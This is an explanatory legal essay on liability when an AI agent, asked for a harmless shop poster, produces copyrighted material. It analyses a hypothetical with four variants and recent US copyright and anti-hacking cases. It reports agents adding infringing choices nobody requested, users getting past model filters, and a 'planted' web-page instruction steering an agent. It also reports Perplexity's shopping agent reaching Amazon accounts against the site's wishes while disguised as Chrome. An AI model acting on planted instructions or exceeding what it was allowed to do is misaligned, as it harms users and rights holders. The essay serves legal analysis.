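# Who is liable when an AI agent causes restricted content to be made or spread

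## How an agent's task becomes restricted content, and the legal terms for responsibility

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking steps itself, such as searching the web, calling other online services or posting to a site. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) distinguishes agents from plain language models, which produce content on request. An agent can take an open-ended goal, plan how to reach it and use outside tools, including image generators, with only limited supervision. The result is sometimes restricted content, which the law forbids people to make, copy or spread, either entirely or without permission. Responsibility is fairly easy to assign when a person asked for that content, but much harder when the person asked for something harmless and the agent, or a service it called, added the restricted material.

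### The poster

A shop owner asks an agent to get a poster for the shop's science-fiction sale and list it on an online marketplace. The agent requests a picture from an image service, adds a title and a price, and posts the listing. The picture shows a well-known film character whose copyright belongs to a studio. The shop has no licence, and the studio's lawyers find the listing. The character could have got into the picture in any of four ways.

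1. Owner-named: the owner's task names the character, and the agent passes the name on.
2. Agent-named: the owner asks only for a science-fiction poster, and the agent writes the character's name into its own request to the image service.
3. Unnamed: neither the owner's task nor the agent's request names a character, and the image service returns one anyway.
4. Planted: while looking for ideas, the agent opens a web page containing an instruction to request the character, and follows it.

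AI agents sometimes make infringing choices when given shop tasks of this kind. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) gave eleven AI models ordinary commercial jobs, including choosing artwork for print-on-demand T-shirts and caps. The pool mixed stock photographs with public-domain ones so similar that only the copyright notice in each file's metadata told them apart. When the instructions didn't mention copyright, the models picked a copyrighted picture in 38% to 50% of the merchandise runs, compared with 33% for people without legal training. A reminder to respect copyright cut the models' rate to between 10% and 25%. These percentages don't carry over to a poster made to order today, because the agents were choosing existing photographs and the newest model dates from December 2025, but a request that is lawful on its face can still lead to an infringing choice.

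OpenAI's and xAI's manuals for programmers describe how the agent-named variant can arise. According to OpenAI's manual, the main model can decide when and how to generate an image, and it automatically revises the prompt first. In the manual's example, a request for a tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf becomes a prompt that puts the scarf on the otter and adds a heartwarming style. In xAI's similar tool, the model decides when to call the image generator, writes the prompt and picks the shape of the picture. The rewriting is meant to produce better pictures, but a model that adds details the user didn't request can also add a famous name. Neither manual gives the rate at which this happens.

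The unnamed variant has more evidence behind it. *AMCR* (2025), a paper on measuring copyright risk in image models, gives the example of a prompt for a plumber with a red hat and blue suspenders, which may return Nintendo's Mario. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, a technical report from Sony AI, tested fourteen image models on 1,809 prompts covering 201 characters, celebrities and logos. Two-thirds of the prompts described the subject without naming it. All fourteen models readily produced recognisable protected subjects, although the eleven commercial ones refused some requests. An automated detector made that judgement, and it does not apply the legal test for infringement. More importantly, a language model that had been given the character's name wrote the nameless descriptions, at up to 60 words each, so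 they were far more specific than a request for "a science-fiction poster". Leaving out the name is therefore no protection, but it is still unclear how often a generic request produces a film character.

There is less evidence for the planted variant. Hui and colleagues found that adding web search raised the rate of copyrighted picks in several of the neutral settings, and they suggest too much trust in retrieved pages as one of several possible reasons. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, cite research in which distracting or deliberately hostile text changed the behaviour of language models. That research makes the planted variant plausible, but it does not show how often an agent would obey an instruction to infringe.

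### Who chooses what, and who sees it

Five parties stand around the poster.

| Party | In the poster case | What it chooses | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The shop owner | The goal, the agent, and whether to check the listing before it goes live (if the product allows that) | The task and the finished listing; the agent's own request only if the product displays it |
| Agent developer | The company that builds the agent | The underlying model, the tools, the refusals, and the points where the agent must stop for approval | Records of the agent's steps, if it keeps them |
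| Deployer | A shop-software firm that offers the agent under its own service | The standing instructions, and which image service and marketplaces to connect | The owner's task and, depending on the set-up, the agent's request |
| Generation service | The image service | The training data, and the filters on prompts and pictures | The prompt that arrives and the picture that leaves |
| Hosting platform | The marketplace | The listing rules, the scanning and the removals | The picture, the title and the seller's account |

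One company can fill several of these roles. xAI runs its image tool on its own servers alongside the model that writes the prompts, so it may supply both the model inside the agent and the generation service. There can also be more than five roles, since companies that sell agents largely obtain the underlying models from other firms, according to Gabison and Xian. If the owner subscribes to the agent directly, there is no separate deployer.

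The order of events matters more than the number of companies involved. In most products, the owner writes a task and then waits while the agent turns it into a request to an image service. Whoever runs the program that calls the service can read that request; OpenAI's tool returns the rewritten prompt in a separate field. The image service receives only the text of the request, so it can't tell whether the character's name came from the owner, the agent or a web page (the owner-named, agent-named and planted variants). The owner can't tell the agent-named, unnamed and planted variants apart, because in each of them the owner asked for a science-fiction poster and got a film character, and nothing in the finished listing shows why. The marketplace sees only the end product in all four variants.

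### Requesting, generating and redistributing

The story of the poster involves three acts, and a party can be responsible for one and not another. Requesting is sending the prompt. Under copyright law, a request doesn't itself copy anything, but it may make the person behind it responsible for the copy that follows. Generating is producing the picture, which happens on the image service's computers. Redistributing is posting, sending or selling the picture.

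Copyright law treats the last two as separate wrongs. Copyright holders have exclusive rights to copy, distribute and digitally transmit their works, as the U.S. Supreme Court summarised in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). They also control derivative works, which are new works based on an existing one, such as a poster of a film character. Suppose that in the unnamed variant the agent stops for approval before posting, and the owner recognises the character and clicks "publish". The owner had no part in choosing the character, so who generated the copy is open to real dispute, but there is very little dispute that the owner redistributed it. The marketplace had nothing to do with making the picture but now displays it to every visitor.

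The same three acts apply to the other main kinds of restricted content, but which act matters depends on the kind. Defamation is a false statement that damages a person's reputation, and it requires publication to somebody else, so an unread false claim in an agent's draft is not yet defamation. Making sexual images of a person without their consent can do harm, and posting them can do far more. Child sexual abuse material is unlawful to make or possess, even if nobody passes it on. No licence or consent can make it lawful, whereas a licence from the studio would have made the poster ordinary merchandise.

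According to the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, a copyright owner claiming infringement must prove both that the work was actually copied and that the output is "substantially similar" to it. Training on the work can be evidence of copying. Generating fictional characters carries a higher risk of infringement because copyright can protect a character separately from any one film.

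### The terms for responsibility

Direct liability is liability for doing the forbidden act oneself. If the owner had drawn the character and printed fifty copies, the owner would be the direct infringer, and an honest belief that the character was free to use would be no defence. The Copyright Act defines an infringer as "anyone who violates" one of the exclusive rights, without requiring knowledge or intent. State of mind does affect statutory damages, which can reach $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) argues that the law should not apply this rule to people who use generative AI, because a user can behave properly and still infringe, and punishment cannot teach anyone to avoid copying they do not control.

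Because direct liability is so strict, courts needed a way to decide whose act it is when a machine makes a copy. Their test is volition, which depends on who caused the copy. In the 1995 case *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom*, a user posted allegedly infringing material to an internet newsgroup, and computers on the network, including those of the provider Netcom, copied it automatically. According to the National Law Review, the court held that Netcom was not a direct infringer because the automatic process lacked volition. A later appeals court, ruling on a remote video recorder for television programmes, attributed volition to "the person who actually presses the button" rather than the company that makes or owns the machine. The term "volition" is misleading, because a person can press the button without knowing that the work is protected. The owner comes close to pressing the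 button in the owner-named variant, but in the other three the owner asked only for a science-fiction poster.

The US Copyright Office does not treat people who only write prompts as the output's authors, and compares them to a client who gives an artist general directions. This seems to help the owner here. *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?* (Goodyear, 2024), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, applies the same reasoning to infringement, arguing that if neither user nor developer controls the expression enough to own it, neither should be automatically responsible for infringement. That inference is weaker than it looks, because someone who photocopies a novel has no creative control over the text but has still copied it.

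Secondary liability is liability for a forbidden act done by someone else. In US copyright it comes in two forms.

Contributory liability covers helping or encouraging another's infringement, and since *Cox v. Sony* it requires intent. One way to show intent is inducement, which means actively encouraging people to infringe, as an image service would by advertising "any film character, no licence needed". The other is to show that the service has no substantial lawful use, but a general image service has many lawful uses.

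In copyright, a party is vicariously liable if it has the right and ability to control what the infringer does and a direct financial interest in the infringement. In the poster case, a marketplace that can delete the listing and takes a cut of each sale comes closest to meeting this test, though it would dispute that an ordinary sales commission is a direct interest in this particular infringement. Outside copyright, vicarious liability depends on the relationship between the parties, as when an employer is liable for wrongs an employee commits on the job. Gabison and Xian distinguish this from the employer's own carelessness in choosing or supervising the worker, which is a primary fault and must be proved separately.

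Liability therefore depends heavily on whether a party is classed as a direct infringer or a secondary one. An owner classed as a direct infringer is liable even without knowing about the infringement, while an image service classed as a secondary party is liable only if someone proves intent or the two elements of vicarious liability. Defendants know this and have reason to dispute how they are classed. The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune sued the AI search company Perplexity in December 2025 for repeating their journalism. According to *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield* (Garhart, 2026), Perplexity responded that it did not "make" the copies in the legal sense.

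### When no one chose the character

Courts developed these tests in cases where a person had chosen the work. Goodyear distinguishes copying by hand, where the infringer was the person who made the copy; copying by machine, where courts needed volition to identify the infringer; and AI output, where there may be no such person. His example is a student who asks a chatbot for a love song and receives lyrics close to Taylor Swift's "Love Story". With an agent, people are even further removed from the output than the student, who at least wrote the prompt. In the agent-named, unnamed and planted variants, none of the five parties chose the character. Someone wrote the planted web page, but that person had no part in the sale and the studio may never find them.

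Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, consider a case in which a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, because they are not legal persons. Mukherjee and Chang argue that the user's instruction is too general and too remote to count as volition. It also gives no evidence of the specific knowledge that contributory liability then required, and the user lacks the ability to supervise that vicarious liability requires. The developer can point to the lawful uses of a general-purpose tool. The article is dated three weeks before the decision in *Cox v. Sony*, which made contributory liability harder to establish. Secondary liability is liability for another's infringement, so if the agent's owner did not make the copy and the agent cannot legally infringe, a court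 might find no infringement for which anyone else could be secondarily liable.

This chain of reasoning holds only if a court accepts its first step, that a general instruction is too remote. The law blog Internet Cases rejects that step, arguing that the test is a "volitional nexus" between a person's purposeful conduct and the machine's act, and that an agent that picks its own means is still pursuing an objective the user supplied. On that view, the shop owner may be the direct infringer in all four variants. If volition instead depends on who selected the character, the owner meets the test in the variant where the owner named it, and probably in no other. The 2025 edition of the Congressional Research Service's briefing says the user and the AI company could each be liable for an infringing output, though the user might not be aware of the work it infringes.

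California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Because it is a state statute, it probably matters more for defamation than for copyright, which is federal law. The owner, developer and deployer all lose this defense, but the statute doesn't settle which of them should be liable.

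## What US secondary copyright liability requires after Cox v. Sony

If the studio can show that the shop owner infringed its copyright, it will probably also want to sue a company with more money, such as the agent developer, the image service or the marketplace. Unless that company made or distributed the copy itself, the studio has to rely on secondary liability, which judges developed over more than a century and the Copyright Act does not expressly create. In March 2026 the Supreme Court made contributory liability much harder to prove but did not change vicarious liability.

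### Sony, Gershwin and Grokster

The Supreme Court's modern rule comes from *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), in which film studios sued the maker and retailers of the Betamax, a machine for recording television at home. Recording a programme to watch later was lawful, but recording it to sell copies was not. A lower court had held the maker liable because it thought infringement was the recorder's most conspicuous or major use. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that selling the Betamax to the public was not contributory infringement because the machine was capable of substantial lawful uses. Patent law has a similar rule. If a product has no use except infringement, a court can infer that the seller wanted customers to infringe. If it also has ordinary uses, the sale alone doesn't support that inference, even if the seller knows that some customers will break the law.

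Lower courts also used a broader test from *Gershwin v. Columbia Artists Management*, a 1971 decision of the federal appeals court in New York. Columbia Artists managed musicians and helped local groups organise concerts, knowing that nobody had licensed the music. The court held that anyone who knows of infringing activity and induces it, causes it or materially contributes to it is a contributory infringer. This test, known as "knowledge plus material contribution", was very useful to copyright owners on the internet because they could give a service the required knowledge by sending it a notice. In the federal courts of California, for example, the operator of a computer system was liable if it knew that specific infringing material was available on the system, could take simple measures to prevent further damage, and kept providing access.

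The Supreme Court never gave the *Gershwin* test much support. Copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson told a 2026 conference that the justices had cited *Gershwin* in *Sony* only as a case about vicarious liability, according to law professor Tushnet's notes in *IPSC Breakout Session 1 Copyright Secondary Liability*.

In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court held that a company is also liable, for inducement, if it takes active steps to encourage infringement, even if its product has lawful uses. The case involved two companies that distributed software for sharing files directly between users. The software had lawful uses, but the companies had advertised it to users of earlier infringing services, declined to filter out infringing files and earned more as use grew. The Court added in a footnote that failing to prevent infringement would not be enough without other evidence of intent.

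### The decision in Cox

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Record companies led by Sony Music hired MarkMonitor to trace illegal song-sharing to particular internet connections, and over roughly two years the firm sent Cox 163,148 notices. Cox responded with warnings, then suspensions, and considered terminating a subscriber's service after thirteen notices. Cox said this system had ended 98% of the infringement identified. Sony replied that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

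A jury found Cox both contributorily and vicariously liable, decided that the infringement was wilful and awarded $1 billion. A federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, upheld only the contributory finding, reasoning that supplying a product knowing that the recipient will use it to infringe is enough for liability. It sent the damages back to be reassessed, but before that happened the US Supreme Court reversed the contributory finding as well.

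Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that the service is tailored to infringement, meaning that it is not capable of substantial or commercially significant lawful uses. Neither applied to Cox, which had discouraged infringement, though weakly, and whose internet service has many lawful uses. Thomas reasoned that Congress normally creates secondary liability expressly, so the Court should not extend it beyond its own precedents. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, says the Court "seemingly" rejected the test of knowledge plus material contribution, which appeals courts had used for more than fifty years.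 "Seemingly" is reasonable because Thomas did not discuss *Gershwin* by name, but it is hard to see what is left of the test for service providers.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with the majority's new rule. She pointed out that *Grokster* had expressly left room for other fault-based rules from the common law, and argued that the Court should have considered aiding and abetting. Under that doctrine, a defendant is liable for taking part in a wrong in order to help it succeed. A court can sometimes infer this intent from knowledge, as in her example of someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it. She concluded that Cox would not be liable under this test either, because the notices it received identified connections rather than people, and the infringer could have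 been anyone in the house or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. She objected that under the majority's rule, a provider would not be liable even for selling a connection to a customer who explained that he needed it because his last provider had cut him off after years of piracy.

Boyden (2025), a law professor who filed a brief in the case, had argued for a wider rule, under which knowledge satisfies the intent requirement for both contributory infringement and aiding and abetting. Even Sotomayor did not go that far. The law professor Jim Gibson remarked at the 2026 conference that her version of aiding and abetting still requires an intent to help the wrongdoer succeed, so adding it to the grounds for liability might change fewer outcomes than it seems.

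Sotomayor's test might change more outcomes for agents, though, because agent developers can know much more than Cox did. A developer's records may show which customer set the task, what the agent requested from the image service and what came back. Suppose a developer learns that a shop is using its agent to sell unlicensed character posters, and keeps running the agent for that shop. The developer could be liable under Sotomayor's test. Under the majority's rule, that knowledge isn't enough without encouragement or a tool tailored to infringement.

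### What happened to the claims against AI companies

Several publishers gave up their contributory claims within months of *Cox*. The New York Times and the Daily News had argued that OpenAI and Microsoft materially contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, a post on a blog that follows AI copyright cases, both newspapers agreed to a dismissal that bars them from bringing those claims again, and the judge refused to let them add new contributory theories against Microsoft. Ziff Davis lost its active claim in the same way but kept the option of returning to a paused claim about newer models, including GPT-5. These orders did not decide whether OpenAI is directly liable for copying the articles itself.

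Another group of publishers, led by Advance Local Media, also dropped their contributory claims. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims* predicts that most of the other contributory claims will not survive, because a model that can create non-infringing works is almost certain to pass the *Sony* test. Inducement claims remain possible in principle, and the studios suing the image generator Midjourney rely on inducement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

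The claim against NVIDIA survived because the plaintiffs, a group of authors, targeted specific scripts rather than a whole AI system. NVIDIA supplies the NeMo Megatron Framework, a toolkit for building language models. The plaintiffs alleged that it came with scripts (small programs) that downloaded and prepared The Pile, a dataset that included about 196,640 books they say were pirated. NVIDIA (2026) argued in a brief that the toolkit was a general-purpose platform and that the plaintiffs were complaining of knowledge and inaction, which *Cox* had ruled out as a basis for liability. On 5 May 2026 the court refused to dismiss the claim. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the court judged the scripts separately from the rest of the toolkit, and that the plaintiffs had alleged the scripts' only purpose was to speed up infringement. The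 court also found inducement plausible without any advertising, because writing and distributing code that fetches infringing files can itself be active encouragement.

A month later, Judge Eumi Lee, in the same federal district, went further. Strike 3 Holdings, which owns adult films, accuses Meta of using BitTorrent to download them for AI training. BitTorrent is a file-sharing system whose users upload pieces of a file to others when they download it. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026), Judge Lee held that giving employees servers, networks and accounts would not be enough after *Cox*. But she let the contributory claim proceed because Meta had allegedly set up an algorithm and private cloud servers, which she called tools tailored to infringe through BitTorrent. Her reasoning mixes the two routes in *Cox*, because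 she classed the conduct as inducement but described it as tailoring. Private cloud servers also have plenty of lawful uses. The order shows how a court could expand the tailoring test in practice by describing a general tool in terms of what it was used for.

Some courts still give weight to knowledge. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz (2026) describe *Grecco v. Twitter*, decided six days after *Cox*, in which a photographer said Twitter had ignored more than 100 notices he sent about his pictures. The court let all three of his copyright theories proceed, distinguishing Cox as a company that had at least tried to discourage infringement. That distinction may not last, because the Supreme Court held that knowledge and insufficient action are not enough for liability, and ignoring a notice is an example of both. A better distinction may be that Twitter hosted the pictures, whereas Cox only carried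 traffic.

*Tesla loses bid to dismiss copyright claim over Musk repost on X* (Rijo, September 2026) reports that a contributory claim against Tesla over Elon Musk's repost of a drone video survived a motion to dismiss. The credit line in the original caption supplied the knowledge element. An agent that reposts pictures it finds online will often encounter similar credit lines, but under *Cox* knowing the owner's name does not by itself prove intent.

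A ruling from five months before *Cox* shows what changed. Music publishers had sued Anthropic because its model Claude reproduced their song lyrics for users. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025), Judge Lee inferred from Anthropic's guardrails, the filters that block certain outputs, that the company knew of specific infringements. The publishers alleged that Anthropic was alerted whenever users asked for their lyrics, and that it had studied cases in which users got past the filters. That knowledge was enough under the old test for the contributory claim to proceed, since Anthropic disputed nothing else, but it would not be enough after *Cox*. The filters would now count in Anthropic's favor, because the Supreme Court treated Cox's warnings and suspensions as evidence against inducement.

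### Vicarious liability

The Fourth Circuit rejected the vicarious liability claim in *Cox* because Cox received no direct financial benefit from its subscribers' infringement, and the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling. Vicarious liability therefore still depends on the lower courts' two elements, control and a direct financial interest, and does not require knowledge of the infringement.

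In the federal courts of the western United States, control means having both the legal right and the practical ability to stop the infringement. A financial interest exists if infringement attracts customers, even if they spend their money on something else. The usual example is a flea market whose operator was liable because buyers came for counterfeit recordings and then paid for admission, parking and food. Saving the cost of a licence does not count as a financial interest.

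Courts have reached different results when applying these elements to AI companies. The court dismissed the vicarious claim against NVIDIA, though Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors' AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs may try again. According to Loeb & Loeb, the court found that NVIDIA controlled its own tools but not what customers did with them, and that the complaint did not show that The Pile attracted customers. The claim against Anthropic survived because the publishers alleged that the company is paid each time someone requests their lyrics and again when Claude produces them. The claim against Meta survived because an employer can control its employees, and because better training data would attract users to Meta's products.

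Two developers whose agents behave the same way could face different liability because of where the software runs and how they bill for it. A developer that runs the agent on its own servers can stop it at any step, while one that gives customers software to run themselves looks more like NVIDIA. An image service that charges for each picture earns something from each infringing picture, while an agent sold for a flat monthly fee is closer to Cox's internet subscription.

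Michael Carroll, another speaker at the 2026 conference, thinks *Cox* will change this test as well. He traces its current elements to *Shapiro, Bernstein*, in which a separate business sold infringing records from a counter inside a department store. In *Grokster*, the Supreme Court stated the rule differently: a company is liable if it profits from someone's direct infringement and declines to use its right to stop it. Tushnet records two arguments Carroll makes from that wording. First, profit is revenue minus cost, so a financial interest might not be enough. Second, a company can't "decline" to act on something it doesn't know about, so the test would require knowledge, and perhaps intent, for a form of liability that courts have treated as strict. Carroll would presume knowledge when the relationship resembles employment. For an online service, he would require more than a contract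 letting it cut off the user, such as a specific notice.

Carroll's reading is natural, and *Cox* suggests that the justices expect lower courts to follow their formulations closely. But the lower courts have not treated the two versions as different. In the Anthropic case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted the *Grokster* wording as a restatement of the older elements, and the Meta order applied those elements after *Cox* without mentioning any change. Courts may also face pressure to broaden vicarious liability. Mark McKenna, speaking at the same conference, asked whether they would stretch it to reach defendants who seem at fault but whom *Cox* now protects.

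### McKenna's alternative from tort law

McKenna, Laura Heymann and Alfred Yen think copyright law goes wrong earlier, by drawing a hard line between direct and secondary liability. Tort law, the general law of wrongs, mostly doesn't draw this line. If two people's conduct combines to cause an injury, both can be wrongdoers in their own right. Someone who helps with a beating is liable for battery, and nobody has to classify that liability as secondary. Liability that is truly for someone else's wrong is rare and depends on a relationship such as employment.

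Under this approach, many companies now called secondary infringers would be either co-infringers or negligent. The co-infringers would be those that induced the copying, supplied a product with no substantial lawful use, or knowingly made a significant contribution as part of a shared purpose. The negligent companies would be like a railway that leaves a passenger in a dangerous area where someone then attacks them. The railway did not commit the attack, so it is liable for its own negligence and pays damages on that basis.

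McKenna also suggests that the intent that matters in tort law is the intent to work with the other party, not to break the law. This would be a large change for agents, because their developers deliberately connect them to image services, and a loose reading could make almost any company in the chain a co-infringer. McKenna limits it by requiring something like a meeting of minds to further the wrongful conduct, which an ordinary contract for access to an image generator would not show. The negligence category fits the planted variant much better, since a developer that ignored a known risk of malicious web pages steering its agent could be careless without wanting anyone to infringe. But copyright law currently has no negligence category, and a Court unwilling to extend secondary liability beyond its precedents is unlikely to add one.

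### The doctrines applied to the poster

The table applies each doctrine to the making of the poster. The defendant is a general-purpose image service or the developer of a general-purpose agent, and neither has advertised film characters. Every row after the first assumes a court has found someone to be the direct infringer.

| | Owner-named | Agent-named | Unnamed | Planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
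| Is anyone the direct infringer? | Probably the owner | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Knowledge plus material contribution (*Gershwin*, before *Cox*) | Possible: the prompt names the character | Possible: the prompt names the character | Unlikely without a notice | Possible: the prompt names the character |
| Inducement (*Grokster*) | No | Only if the developer's instructions steer the agent towards famous characters | No | No for the companies; the web page's author did encourage the copying |
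| Tailored service (*Sony*, *Cox*) | No | No | No | No |
| Aiding and abetting (Sotomayor) | Possible if the company knew this customer would infringe and went ahead | Weak: the customer had no such plan | No | No for the companies |
| Vicarious liability, current test | Possible with control and a direct financial benefit | Possible on the same conditions | Possible on the same conditions | Possible on the same conditions |
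| Vicarious liability, Carroll's reading | Possible if the company knew and let it happen | Possible if the company knew and let it happen | Unlikely without a notice | Possible if the company knew and let it happen |

The studio could have trouble proving that either company knew about the infringement, because a character's name passing through a company's computers doesn't mean an employee knew. In the Anthropic case, the publishers alleged alerts and internal studies as well as the prompts. After *Cox*, that difficulty matters much less for contributory liability, since knowledge would not be enough even if the studio proved it. The studio's best chance against either company is now vicarious liability, or an argument that the company made the copy itself.

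### What counts as tailored for an agent's skill or script

A general-purpose agent will easily pass the *Sony* test, but the NVIDIA ruling suggests that a court may judge an agent's skills separately from the agent. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a particular job, such as formatting a spreadsheet or designing a poster. A narrow skill is much more likely than a general-purpose agent to have no lawful use.

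A developer might supply the shop owner's agent with any of three skills. The first designs posters on any subject and obviously has lawful uses. The second contains a list of film characters, with detailed descriptions for getting an image service to draw them. A shop with a licence could use it lawfully, and perhaps so could a parodist. It could therefore pass the tailoring test, since the Betamax needed only to be capable of substantial lawful uses. Inducement would be the better claim, because the list reads as an instruction to request the characters, and the NVIDIA court did not require advertising. The third skill downloads posters from a site that hosts only pirated artwork, and it would fail even the *Sony* test.

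NVIDIA's scripts are harder to classify than the early ruling suggests. The Pile contains more than the disputed books, and NVIDIA says it trained one of its models on other parts of the dataset. If customers could do the same, a script that fetches The Pile has a lawful use. The court accepted the plaintiffs' description because a judge must assume at that stage that the complaint is true. The classification would also change for a script that downloads whichever dataset the customer names, because the customer would then make the infringing choice.

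None of these cases covers an agent that writes a script during a task, uses it once and deletes it. Under the wording of the test, a script that can only copy one protected picture is tailored to infringement. But courts use tailoring as evidence of what a provider intended, and no person at the developer designed the script or knew of it. It would make more sense to judge the tool the developer supplied, which is the agent's general ability to write code. Otherwise a developer would become an intentional infringer whenever its agent wrote a sufficiently narrow program.

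### When no person is the direct infringer

Courts enforce the requirement that somebody else has infringed for both contributory and vicarious liability. In March 2025, before the guardrail ruling, Judge Lee dismissed both claims in the publishers' suit against Anthropic. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that it was not enough to allege that unidentified users might ask for lyrics. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic scores dismissal of secondary liability DMCA CMI claims of Concord Music* (2025) adds that the vicarious claim failed for this reason alone, although the publishers had adequately alleged a financial benefit.

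The publishers could solve their problem by adding facts to the complaint, since someone had presumably typed each request. In the agent-named, unnamed and planted variants of the poster case, the studio might identify everyone involved and still find that no person asked for the character. Hiring a human contractor doesn't create that problem. When Disney engaged a visual effects company that allegedly used another firm's software without permission, the software's owners sued Disney for secondary infringement and could name the effects company as the infringer. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Rearden v. TWDC Enterprises 18 Corp* (2025), the court permanently dismissed the contributory claim. If an AI agent took the contractor's place, the studio could not name it as the infringer unless the law changed to treat software as a wrongdoer, as Goodyear proposes.

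The Meta case offers one way for a court to find an infringer without going that far. Strike 3 alleges that Meta's algorithm picked files by keyword, so that adult films and cartoons with a word in common arrived on the same day. On the direct claim, the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that an inference of a coordinated effort by Meta to gather data was enough, whether or not Meta had targeted Strike 3's films in particular. So a company may be the direct infringer even though no person selected the work. The comparison with the poster is incomplete, because Meta allegedly set its software to download and upload files, which infringes whenever the files are protected, while the shop owner set the agent to get a poster. Still, the order weakens the argument that a machine's choice of work always breaks the link between the infringement and the people running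 the machine.

A studio can also sue over the posting of a copy instead of its making. If the owner approves the listing, the owner distributes and displays the copy, and the marketplace's liability can be based on that act. If the agent posts without asking, the same difficulty arises as with the making. The Copyright Act gives owners the right "to authorize" copying as well as to copy, and Shyam Balganesh complained at the 2026 conference that the Supreme Court had overlooked those words in both *Sony* and *Cox*. James Grimmelmann, who has been surveying all such US doctrines, thinks an appeals court decision has probably ended liability for authorisation alone, so those words may not cover an owner who lets an agent act at its own discretion.

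Grimmelmann's survey also includes rules that don't require a completed infringement. Federal law, for example, already forbids people to distribute technology that they designed mainly to break copy protection or that they knowingly market for that purpose. Congress could write a similar rule for agent skills, and a studio could then sue the supplier without first finding a human infringer.

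## The view that the user should answer

If no company counts as the infringer and software can't be one, the simplest solution is to say that the shop owner made the copy. On this view an agent is a tool, like a photocopier, and whoever uses it is liable for what it produces. The owner wanted a poster, chose the agent and will keep the money if the poster sells. The developer built something that people use for many other jobs, and nobody there knows about this shop's science-fiction sale.

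Holding the user liable is also practical. The studio's lawyers can start from the seller's account on the marketplace, without working out whose software wrote which prompt. A developer that knows users will answer for their own tasks can release a general-purpose agent without trying to foresee every unlawful use.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, has defended a similar rule for web browsing. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), EFF and four other organisations, including the browser maker Mozilla, told an appeals court that developers are not liable when users visit a website with their tools. Otherwise, they argued, websites could forbid password managers and screen readers, and only rich or reckless companies would dare to make such tools. They cited Facebook, which in 2020 threatened the developers of a small browser that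 changed how Facebook's pages looked. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, filed a brief on the same side and welcomed the resulting decision as "a win for user control".

Neither organisation was writing about infringing posters, and denying that the developer is liable does not establish that the user is. AI companies come closer to claiming that the user is liable, both in their terms of service and as defendants in copyright suits. Perplexity, the AI search company that the newspapers are suing, has argued in two separate lines of litigation that the user is the one who acts.

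### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. EFF's brief describes three components. The browser runs on the user's computer and fetches pages from Amazon, as any browser would. The Assistant runs inside the browser and does the clicking. Perplexity's AI models run on the company's servers. When a user asks for an item, the Assistant sends those servers screenshots of the page and receives instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, and the user's password stays on the user's computer.

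Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant's traffic. In October 2025 Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, Search Engine Journal reports. Perplexity replied in a blog post that the Assistant visits a site "with your credentials, your permissions, and your rights" (quoted in Sneos, 2025).

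Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and its California counterpart. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

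Judge Maxine Chesney thought the question was close, but on 9 March 2026 she ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her reasoning that Perplexity entered the accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused her order about a week later and heard the appeal in June.

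At that hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that, contrary to Perplexity's picture, perhaps the user hands Perplexity the key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he added, according to a report on Stockopedia. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

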